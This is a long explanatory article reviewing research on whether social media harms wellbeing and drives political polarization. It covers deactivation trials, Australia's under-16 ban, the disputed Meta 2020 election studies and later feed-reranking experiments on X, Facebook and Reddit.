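Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* in 2024 and argued that the research does not support his causal claim. Large studies mostly find small or mixed associations, which may arise because young people who are already struggling use social media more. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. In 2024 Christopher Ferguson pooled experiments on social media and found an average effect that he could not distinguish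 from zero.

An association that explains 0.4% of the variation is a correlation of about 0.06. We would then expect a teenager whose use is two standard deviations (SD) above average to score about 0.13 SD lower on wellbeing than an average user. Haidt's side objects that this figure combines social media with television and other screens, and girls with boys, and that the correlation for girls and social media is closer to 0.2. A girl with the same heavy use would then score about 0.4 SD lower than a girl with average use, which is a large gap.

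But a larger correlation could still be the result of reverse causation. Researchers on the election project used their own data to estimate the effect of Facebook and Instagram with the two methods most studies use, comparing heavy users with light users and following the same people over time. Both methods gave estimates that were off in unpredictable directions, sometimes with the wrong sign. If that is true of teenagers as well, we can't learn much about what social media does to them from a correlation of either 0.06 or 0.2.

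Experiments address reverse causation, so Ferguson's null result is a more serious challenge to Haidt. Haidt's defenders reply that many of the pooled experiments were too short, and that experiments on individuals miss network effects. The second objection is sound, but it makes Haidt's claim hard to test. The college study, which did capture network effects, found a harm of only about 0.1 SD.

One problem with the timing argument is that many other things changed for young people over the same years, including the economy after 2008 and how readily doctors screened for depression. Haidt answers that similar rises appeared in several other countries at about the same time, which a purely American cause could not explain. Sceptics reply that the pattern across countries is uneven.

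Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook's arrival accounts for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019, or 3 percentage points out of 12. They had to assume that Facebook's effect stayed the same for 15 years and did not build up with longer use, and their own results cast doubt on the second assumption. The true share could be well above or below 24%, but the estimate suggests that social media could be a substantial cause of the increase without being the main one.

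Both sides quote the 2023 report of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Its committee concluded that the research did not show population-level changes in health, but accepted that social media can harm some young people and help others. It did not say that the platforms are safe.

### Newer trials, and Australia's ban

Before the election project, seven trials had asked people to stay off social media for at least a week. Allcott and Gentzkow's team pooled them and found an average benefit of 0.11 SD, nearly twice their own estimate for Facebook. The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 SD, and the lowest and highest both came from trials with about 150 people. Results from small trials vary more by chance, and the striking ones are probably easier to publish, so the lower estimate from the larger experiment is more reliable.

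Some recent studies found less benefit from quitting social media. In 2025 Laura Lemahieu and colleagues pooled ten abstinence trials and found no significant effect on positive emotion, negative emotion or life satisfaction. In *Does Putting Down Your Smartphone Make You Happier?*, Walsh, Regan and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to restrict either all digital media or only social media. Those who restricted all digital media reported higher life satisfaction and less loneliness and stress. Those who restricted only social media became more mindful but also felt more negative emotion. This suggests that what people do with the time they save matters, which fits the finding that most of the time saved by leaving Facebook went to other apps.

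Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes a plan for a much broader trial by a team that includes Joshua Tucker, one of the election-project researchers. After pilots with 894 people in three countries, the team plans to test the effects of reducing social media use for two weeks, with more than 8,000 participants in 23 countries and wellbeing as one of the main outcomes. Meta ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, but never published it.

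Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. No experiment has tried this. In principle, such a law could remove the pressure on children to use the platforms their friends use. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report of the internet regulator's two-year evaluation, compares surveys of 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents before the law took effect and three months after. Sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress and wellbeing had not changed.

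The early results of Australia's social media ban for under-16s provide almost no evidence on whether social media harms children, because most of them were still using it. The share with an account fell only from 52.4% to 42.1%, and half of those who still had one said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. The Straits Times' *Most Aussie teens still on social media 3 months after ban* reports that the share using at least one restricted platform fell from nearly 86% to just over 81%. A separate study of 408 adolescents, described in Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), found that more than 85% of under-16s were still on the platforms, some through fake or borrowed accounts.

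If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.1 SD, average wellbeing would rise by only 0.01 SD, because the share of children with accounts fell by only about 10 percentage points. With 803 children and a strict 1% significance threshold, and assuming a correlation of 0.6 between each child's two answers, the survey could reliably detect only a change of at least about 0.11 SD, which is about ten times larger.

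The children's views of their peers did change. The share who agreed most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought kids without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. eSafety cautions that this may reflect the publicity around the law more than the loss of accounts. Still, if the fear of missing out keeps young people on the platforms, it should be the first thing to change. About 20% of the children said the law had affected them badly, 11.5% said it had affected them well, and 65.4% reported no effect.

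The evaluation also has no comparison group of children without a ban, so it can't separate the law's effect from the time of year. For instance, the children did more homework at the second survey, probably because the first ran into the summer holidays. eSafety scheduled another survey for June and July 2026 and will follow the families until late 2027. Some effects may take even longer to appear, since a child who was ten when the law began has not yet reached the ages researchers worry about most. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports research suggesting that the age of first use, along with parents and schools, may matter as much as restricting access.

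### A platform is more than its ranking algorithm

Suppose that we accept the figure of 0.060 SD for Facebook. It still does not tell us what engagement-based ranking does to people's mood, because leaving Facebook removes the friends' photos, the groups, the notifications and the adverts along with the algorithm. The two effects answer different questions:

- Effect of the platform = wellbeing with Facebook as it is − wellbeing doing something else
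- Effect of the ranking = wellbeing with Facebook as it is − wellbeing with Facebook and a different feed

If the wellbeing of people who have left Facebook is set at 0, users of Facebook as it is are at −0.06. A deactivation experiment can't show how much of this difference is due to the ranking, because it doesn't test a chronological feed. If users of a chronological feed would also be at −0.06, the ranking does no harm. If they would be at 0, it does all of the harm. If they would be at −0.10 because the chronological feed is so full of spam, the ranking protects them.

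The college study is the clearest evidence that a social network can lower wellbeing without a ranking algorithm. As *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out, the early site had profiles and friend lists but no content feed or general photo sharing. Students had to look up each other's pages, and their mental health still got worse. The study doesn't show whether a ranked feed might do more damage, by putting the most envied posts in front of everyone, or less, by showing people more of what they enjoy.

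Deactivation experiments may also understate any harm from ranking, because people who quit one ranked feed mostly move to another. In the election project, people who deactivated Instagram spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and similar apps, so the experiment largely compared one recommender system with several others.

To measure the effect of the ranking alone, someone has to change the feed for randomly chosen users, leave them on the platform and ask how they feel. By the formula given earlier, a platform would need only about 4,400 survey answers in each group to detect an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook. If one change to the ranking had a tenth of that effect, detecting it would take about 440,000 answers per group, which only the platforms could easily collect.

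## What did the 2020 election studies find, and why are they disputed?

In autumn 2020, Meta let outside academics help run this kind of test on political attitudes as part of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, which also produced the results on mood. Meta changed the feeds of tens of thousands of American users for weeks or months while they stayed on the platform, and surveyed them before and after the presidential election. The changes greatly altered what people saw but hardly affected their political attitudes. Most critics accept the results but disagree about how to interpret them.

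### Who chose the questions and who held the data

Meta's researchers approached Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who recruited 15 more academics. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the academics proposed and selected the questions, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block a paper because of its findings. The teams also pre-registered their analyses by filing a plan of what they would test before they had the data, which stops researchers from testing dozens of outcomes and reporting only the favorable ones.

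Meta kept control of the raw data. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, collected the data. Meta's staff ran the code that prepared the platform records, and the academics reviewed that code. For results covering all American users, the academics saw only aggregates. Meta paid the costs of the research but did not pay the academics, several of whom had previously received grants or fees from the company. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project independently, called the studies rigorous but concluded that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers" (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

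### Three changes to the feed

Three of the experiments changed participants' feeds for three months, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The main outcome was affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. The researchers also measured issue polarization (how far apart the two sides are on policy), political knowledge and participation.

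In the first experiment, Meta gave some participants a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram. The team had predicted this would reduce polarization. The table gives average shares of the Facebook feed. The chronological figures in the first three rows are calculated from the percentage changes the project reported.

| Share of the Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% |
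| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Content from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Content from the other political side | 20.7% | 18.7% |

Facebook's ranking showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, but considerably more uncivil content. People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the site. This agrees with the platforms' own long-running holdouts but not with the leaked test in which time spent rose. Some of that time went to competitors, with about two extra hours on TikTok and five and a half on YouTube over the study period, according to Iyer's summary. Polarization, knowledge and participation did not change significantly.

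In the second experiment, Meta removed all reshared posts from some participants' Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Andrew Guess of Princeton, who co-led both experiments, pointed out that most political news in people's feeds arrives through reshares, and that reshares include more trustworthy news than untrustworthy news. Participants without reshares knew less about the news, by about 0.07 standard deviations, and were no less polarized.

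The third experiment tested the echo chamber, the idea that people become more extreme because their feeds mostly repeat their own side's views. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how much of people's feeds came from like-minded sources. The median American user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from the other side. About one user in five, or nearly 48 million of 231 million monthly users, got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Politics made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

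Meta ranked posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of half of 23,377 participants, as far as it could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. On a typical day, a participant in the control group saw 143 like-minded posts out of 267, and a treated participant saw 92 out of 255. Posts from sources that lean neither way filled most of the freed space. Treated participants engaged less with like-minded posts overall, but they were more likely to engage with each one they saw.

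None of the eight attitudes that Nyhan and colleagues had chosen in advance changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03 SD. The eighth, on vote choice and views of the candidates, was 0.056 SD, in the direction of more consistent partisanship among people who saw less from their own side. The team also estimated 272 effects for subgroups, such as conservatives or people with low digital literacy, and found none that was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

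### No political adverts, or no Facebook

Removing political adverts also had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout, campaign donations or views of the candidates, among either Democrats or Republicans. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues hid these adverts from some users in samples of 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram for the six weeks before the election. One likely reason for the result is that campaigns showed presidential adverts mostly to their own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money.

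In the most drastic experiment, already described, researchers paid people to deactivate their accounts. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results, not all of which were null.

Political participation fell by 0.167 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.090 SD among those who left Instagram, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Turnout did not change. People who left Facebook became worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 SD. They may also have become better at rejecting circulating misinformation, such as the claim that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, but that gain of 0.042 SD was not statistically significant after correction for testing many outcomes.

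Leaving Facebook also seemed to reduce votes for Donald Trump. The estimated effect is equivalent to 1.3% of participants switching from Trump to Joe Biden, which would matter in a close election. It narrowly missed the threshold the team had set in advance (p = 0.015 before correction, 0.076 after). Opinions of Trump also barely changed, and the team calculated that a change that small would normally accompany less than a third of the estimated shift in votes. The true effect is probably smaller than the estimate and could be zero.

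### How separate the audiences were

One of the project's papers, which involved no experiment, tracked 640,000 links to political news among 208 million American adults on Facebook from September 2020 to February 2021. It measured how much conservatives and liberals saw the same links.

The paper used a segregation index, which compares the audiences of the news that conservatives and liberals see. If the average conservative sees news whose audience is 70% conservative, and the average liberal sees news whose audience is 35% conservative, the index is 0.35, which is about what the researchers found for news sites. The links people saw were more segregated than the links they could have seen, and the links they clicked or shared were more segregated still. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm and people's own networks and choices together. News shared by pages and groups had more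 one-sided audiences than news shared by friends.

Far more links circulated almost entirely among conservatives than almost entirely among liberals, and 97% of the links that fact-checkers rated false had more conservative than liberal viewers. These findings show that Facebook's news audience was divided, but the experiments above are better evidence on whether the division made anyone more hostile.

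### How large an effect the experiments rule out

The three feed experiments estimated effects on affective polarization close to zero, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.03 standard deviations. The deactivation team ruled out effects larger than about 0.04 standard deviations on issue polarization and on belief in the election's legitimacy, and effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points on turnout.

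Affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. The feed experiments therefore rule out an effect, within the study period, larger than about a year and a half of the national trend. That is a tight limit for individuals over a few months.

The deactivation experiments may have found a small effect, even though their results are called null. Leaving Facebook lowered affective polarization by 0.031 SD (interval 0.000 to 0.062), and leaving Instagram lowered it by 0.030 SD (interval −0.003 to 0.064). Neither estimate is significant after the correction. But the two experiments had separate samples and produced almost the same estimate, and their precision-weighted average is about 0.031 SD, with an interval of roughly 0.008 to 0.053. This average is only suggestive, because nobody pre-registered it and it treats two different platforms as one.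 An effect of that size would not be trivial, since it would undo a year and a half of the national trend in five weeks. It would, however, be an effect of the whole platform, not of the ranking.

The team concluded that if Facebook contributes to polarization, the effect "is either small or accumulates over a longer period than 5 wk".

### The emergency measures

The objection that drew the most attention concerns the control group. Around the election, Meta made temporary changes to Facebook's ranking, which it called "break glass" measures, to slow the spread of claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 of them. The paper on the chronological feed did not report these changes, although they altered the ranked feed it used as its control.

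Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on how often users viewed links to news sites. The share of views that went to untrustworthy sites fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March 2021. The experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (the same gap as in the table above, but measured relative to the chronological feed). Bagchi's team argues that a considerable part of this difference may come from the emergency measures.

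We can estimate how much:

1. The ranked feed had 0.591 times as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed.
2. If the measures had cut that content by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal ranked feed would have had 0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78 times as much, a gap of 22%.
3. If they applied only from election day, which covers 51 of the 91 days, they would have cut the average by about 13%. The normal gap would then be about 32%.

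On these assumptions, the measures explain between a fifth and a half of the gap, and Facebook's ordinary ranking still showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed. The estimate is rough because Bagchi and colleagues rated news sites, while the experiment counted posts from accounts with repeated misinformation reports. They also concede that a surge of false claims around the election might have inflated their 24% figure, and that their period and the experiment's don't fully match. Iyer notes that a later paper from the project suggests the measures started earlier, since views of widely shared misinformation fell to almost nothing in the two weeks before the vote.

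As far as misinformation goes, this probably does not undermine the result on attitudes by much. Without a 24% cut, untrustworthy sources would have made up about 3.4% of the ranked feed instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed raised that share by more than twice that difference, with no detectable change in attitudes. But the public does not know what most of the 63 changes did or when they took effect. If some of them made the feed calmer in other ways, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild version of Facebook.

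The original paper had already included a warning that a different ranking system might have given different results. Its authors also published a letter in reply, according to Courthouse News. Thorp and Vinson (2024) discussed the criticism in *Context matters in social media*, an editorial in the same journal, *Science*. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editorial's position is that the emergency efforts may have influenced the paper's conclusions.

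According to an LSE article, the authors did not know about the measures. That may be true of the academics, but it is hard to believe of all the authors, since 12 of them came from Meta, according to University College Dublin. The academics had pre-registered their part of the experiment, but Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm.

The episode also suggests that ranking makes a real difference to what people see. If Bagchi's team is right, a set of ranking changes at Meta reduced exposure to untrustworthy news by a quarter. Some Facebook employees have claimed that the company later withdrew the changes for the sake of growth.

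### Three months after many years

By 2020 most participants had used Facebook for years, and a few months of a different feed may not undo any effects of that use. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their design cannot capture "cumulative effects over years" and call for longer experiments and tests on new users. They also point out that the effect did not differ between long-time and recent users. This is only weak evidence against long-term effects, because an experiment that finds no effect in any group has little chance of finding a difference between groups.

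The result becomes more useful if we ask how fast an acquired attitude fades. The surveys took place in November and December, on average about two months into the experiment. Suppose that the old feed had raised a user's polarization by some amount, that the new feed removes the cause completely, and that the excess then fades at a steady rate. With intervals of ±0.03 SD, the experiments could exclude the following:

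| Time for half of the excess to fade | Share gone after two months | Smallest built-up effect that the experiments exclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 75% | 0.04 SD |
| 6 months | 21% | 0.15 SD |
| 2 years | 5.6% | 0.53 SD |

At the average yearly rate, affective polarization would have risen by about 0.29 SD between 2006, when Facebook opened to the public, and 2020. The experiments rule out that the feed caused that whole rise if attitudes fade with a half-life of six months, but not if the half-life is two years. Even then, the feed is unlikely to have caused all of it, because the trend began decades before Facebook existed.

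The dispute therefore depends partly on how fast attitudes fade. Nyhan and colleagues note that the effects of information on opinions are often small and temporary, which favours the upper rows. Someone who thinks the feed shapes people's identities, friendships or group memberships will favour the last row.

Most of the experiments also removed or reduced something in people's feeds. For ethical reasons, Nyhan's team reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and it acknowledged that an increase might polarize people more than a decrease would depolarize them. Because Meta changed the feeds of scattered individuals, the experiments could not detect collective effects.

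### One unusual election

Affective polarization among American voters reached a record high in 2020, and people heard about the campaign everywhere, so a change to one app may have mattered less than it would in a quieter year. There is some evidence for this. A smaller experiment before the 2018 midterms found that leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 SD, while the 2020 experiment ruled out effects larger than about 0.04 SD. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the saturation of a presidential campaign may explain the difference, or that the two studies asked about different issues. Not every effect depends on the year, since both experiments found that people who left Facebook knew less about the news.

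The researchers claim little beyond their setting. They say the deactivation results should inform views about the last weeks of high-profile national elections, and Nyhan and colleagues ask for replications in other countries. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger is more pessimistic. He grants that the project is the best work of its kind, but thinks his objection to one-off experiments applies to it too, so its precise estimates may not hold anywhere else. He also complains that the papers define an echo chamber inconsistently.

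### Do the surveys move at all?

Party loyalty is also relatively stable, so surveys of people's feelings about the two parties might not detect a modest influence from the feed. A null result might therefore reflect the choice of survey question more than the feed's effect.

But some survey answers in the same project did change. Between 4 and 16 November, belief in the legitimacy of the election dropped substantially among Republicans and rose substantially among Democrats. About 20% of the control group in the Facebook deactivation experiment reported a different vote from the one they had said they planned to cast. Deactivation also changed participation, news knowledge and mood. Stable attitudes also make an experiment more sensitive, because the researchers can subtract what each person said beforehand. Nyhan's team could have detected a change in affective polarization as small as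 0.019 SD in its sample.

So the surveys could detect change. But they can't show whether a lost election, which shifted opinion within days, affects people in the same way as a feed that influences them slowly.

### Meta's account and the researchers'

When the first four papers came out, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote the company's public summary, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). His main claim is that the experiments add to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta’s platforms alone cause harmful ‘affective’ polarization". Clegg also says that the questions are not fully settled, and he reports the individual findings correctly.

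The experiments showed that changing a feature for three months did not reduce polarization among existing users. Clegg's wording concerns whether the feature *causes* polarization, which the experiments could not settle because it includes any effect the feature had in earlier years. Stroud and Tucker were more careful, saying that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change political attitudes, and that "what we don't know is why". They suggested that the change may have been too short, that the platforms may have already been around for too long, or that people may get their information from many other places. If either of the first two explanations is right, the platforms could still have caused considerable harm.

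Clegg also left out findings that look worse for Meta. He did not mention that Facebook's ranking showed users more uncivil posts than a chronological feed would have, or that conservatives made up most of the audience for nearly all the false news links. He wrote that people who saw less like-minded content were more likely to engage with what remained, but not that their total engagement with like-minded content fell. He quoted Wagner on the null results without mentioning Wagner's view that Meta had set the agenda.

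Much of the press repeated Meta's interpretation of the studies. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* accuses Meta of a "self-serving distortion of the results" that many headlines echoed, and Hendrix and Barrett (2024), in *The Politics of Social Media Research*, describe headlines suggesting that concerns about Facebook were perhaps overblown. The researchers interpreted the results more narrowly. Guess told Princeton's school of public affairs (SPIA, 2023) that ranking and resharing substantially shape what people encounter on the platforms, but that his team had found "limited evidence" that this affected their political attitudes and behaviour elsewhere.

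## What have experiments run without the platforms found since?

The 2020 experiments depended on Meta to change the feeds and collect the data. Researchers have since found ways to experiment on feeds without a platform's help, and have detected small political effects that the 2020 studies did not. Their findings conflict on which attitudes changed.

### How outsiders can change a feed

The simplest method is to pay people to change a setting. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. Researchers can randomly assign people to one of the tabs and pay them to stay on it. This tests the platform's real algorithm and can cover phones as well as computers. But it can only compare options the platform already offers, and researchers mostly have to rely on participants' own reports that they complied.

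A browser extension, a small program that a user adds to Chrome or a similar browser, gives researchers more control:

1. When the user opens the site, the extension intercepts the posts that the platform has sent.
2. It forwards their text to the researchers' server, where a language model or another classifier scores each post.
3. The server returns the posts in a new order, and the browser displays them.

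The control group's posts make the same trip and come back unchanged, so both groups wait equally long for their feeds.

A browser extension can't change what people see in a phone app, where most social media use happens. It also receives only the batch of posts, often about 50, that the platform has already picked for the user, so researchers who want to add posts have to find them elsewhere, for example in other participants' feeds.

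Recruitment is hard too, because people must agree to install the software and then keep it installed. One team contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to get 9,386 participants.

### What happened when people switched X's algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used the payment method in the summer of 2023. The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, randomly assigned them to one of the two tabs, and offered them $2.50 to stay there for about seven weeks and answer a second survey. In all, 4,965 people finished.

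Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one on each group. Of the 1,206 chronological users, 580 switched to the algorithmic feed and 626 kept the feed they had. Of the 3,759 algorithmic users, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 kept theirs.

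People who switched from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one used the platform more and became more conservative on policy and current events. They moved 0.12 SD on an index of all the questions on these topics, with a 95% range of 0.04 to 0.21. They gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, were more likely to reject the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and leaned more towards Russia's side on the war in Ukraine. Those who switched the other way showed no significant change (0.02 SD, also in the conservative direction).

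Neither switch detectably changed affective polarization, party loyalty or wellbeing.

| Outcome at the end | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chosen priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
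| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Everyone who had spent time on the algorithm, whether for seven weeks or much longer, gave similar answers. Only the people who stayed on the chronological feed throughout answered differently. This is what we would expect if the algorithm had a lasting effect that arrived fairly quickly. The gap between the chronological users and everyone else could partly reflect their backgrounds, since the chronological users were older, whiter and more likely to have a degree. But which chronological users switched was random, so background can't explain the difference between the first two columns.

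The asymmetry between switching on and switching off is probably real. If switching off simply reversed switching on, the two estimates would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14 SD, and the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.05 for that sum, which puts it almost three standard errors from zero. This test is needed because one significant result and one non-significant result do not prove that two effects differ.

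The size of the effect is less certain. The switch-on comparison included only 1,206 people, so an estimate had to exceed about 0.08 SD to be significant. Because only fairly large estimates could pass that threshold, the true effect may be smaller than 0.12 SD. Republicans and Independents seem to account for most of the effect, while Democrats changed little, but the sample is too small to test that difference reliably.

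The wellbeing result is relevant to the earlier question of whether the ranking, rather than the whole platform, makes people unhappy. Switching the algorithm off lowered wellbeing by an estimated 0.01 SD, and the p-value implies that any true improvement was at most about 0.03 SD. That limit is half the benefit people got from leaving Facebook in 2020, though X is a different platform.

### Why switching off might not undo switching on

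Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persisted because the algorithm changed whom people followed. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that participants would have seen in each tab. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists supplied 21.5% and 27.3%. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, and liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%.

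A user keeps following the accounts she found through the algorithm, so she still sees their posts after she switches to the chronological feed.

Data on which accounts users followed fit this explanation. Chronological users who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological tabs, which they had supposedly not been reading, was 9 percentage points higher than in the chronological tabs of users who had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment.

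But these samples are small. Data on followed accounts exist for only 2,387 participants, of whom 556 had started on the chronological feed. Among those 556, the difference in following any conservative account is about ten people. The check on the chronological tabs relies on the 599 participants who ran the extension at the end, most of whom had probably started on the algorithmic feed.

The claim that the algorithm's effects persist comes from comparing users who had actively chosen the chronological feed with users who had kept the default. The experiment did not switch anyone to the algorithm and back. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other traits, and the asymmetry remained. They concede that the groups may still differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much control people like to have over what they see. An experiment could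 separate these explanations by switching chronological users to the algorithm for seven weeks, switching them back, and hiding the accounts they had newly followed for a random half of them.

If the explanation is right, it helps account for the null result of the 2020 chronological feed experiment, in which longtime users kept the pages and groups they had joined under the ranked feed's influence. It also fits the deactivation experiments, which cut people off from those pages and groups entirely and found signs of political effects.

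The main outcome in the 2020 studies was affective polarization, or hostility between the parties. In the X experiment, this did not change even when people switched the algorithm on, so that experiment gives no evidence that the 2020 studies missed a persistent effect on polarization.

The result also comes from one platform in one summer, less than a year after Elon Musk bought it. A platform's owner can change what its algorithm favours without telling anyone, even during an experiment. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company, so he may not have caused the tilt. But nothing suggests that every platform's algorithm would push opinion in this direction.

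### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between two tabs changes many things about a feed at once, but in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of post. *Science* published their work in 2025. Their browser extension used a language model to score political posts on X for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four of the eight features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the posts in participants' normal feeds.

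The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of ordinary feeds followed by seven days of changed ones. It had two parts, each with its own control group:

- **Less hostility (727 people).** The extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91%.
- **More hostility (529 people).** The extension inserted hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. This raised exposure by 23%.

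Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. A day after the experiment ended, those who had seen less hostility were 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with three to three and a half years of the national trend.

Each result is only just significant, with p-values of 0.035 and 0.036. Together they are stronger, because two separate samples moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. If the results are treated as two measurements of the same effect, the combined estimate is about three standard errors from zero. The participants are also unlikely to have guessed what the researchers wanted. Most of them (74%) reported no effect on their experience of X, and Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University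 that users basically couldn't notice the re-ranking.

It is harder to explain why removing nine tenths of the hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. The inserted posts may have been more striking because users would not otherwise have seen them. Chance may also have moved one of the estimates, as both ranges are wide enough to allow for that.

Piccardi and colleagues also asked people how they felt while they were scrolling. Seeing less hostility lowered anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, and seeing more raised both by similar amounts. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. They found no significant change in time spent, likes or reshares, but with so few people they could have missed a change that would matter to a platform.

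The study included only people who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds were at least 5% political. The 5% requirement excluded about a quarter of those who passed the technical checks. The researchers told participants to use X only in a web browser.

### Five algorithms on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit, and to a much longer period that covered the 2024 presidential election. They invited other researchers to submit ideas for better feeds, and a panel of judges picked three. The organisers added two more, which used tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that also helped to fund the study. All five aimed to show people more constructive content:

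1. *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if a classifier detected qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
2. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved insults, moral outrage and similar content down.
3. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative praising a Democrat.
4. *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
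5. *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, on topics the user already read about.

The team pre-registered ten main outcomes and planned to pool all five algorithms and compare them with a control group. Pooling makes sense if most of the algorithms work a little, because detecting a small effect from each one alone would take a much larger sample. Across all five, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. One part of the index, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other, fell by about 1.5 degrees, but that change was not significant on its own at the 5% level.

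About half of the reduction in polarization came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. That counts as depolarization by the usual measure, but it isn't quite what most people would want from a friendlier feed.

| Algorithm | Polarization (SD) | Experience of the platforms (SD) | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
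| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016 | −0.37 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 |

All five point estimates for polarization are negative, but only *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* and *Add News* had individually significant effects. *Add News* was meant to teach people about current events. It didn't, but it reduced polarization as much as any of the others.

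The pooled effect on polarization has a p-value of about 0.02, which would not remain significant after a strict correction for ten outcomes. The evidence that the new feeds made the platforms worse to use is stronger. An index of whether people had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection or seen something harmful fell by 0.038 SD, with a p-value of about 0.002. Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often upsetting and that the added posts may have displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. The new feeds had no detectable effect on wellbeing, news knowledge or support for political violence.

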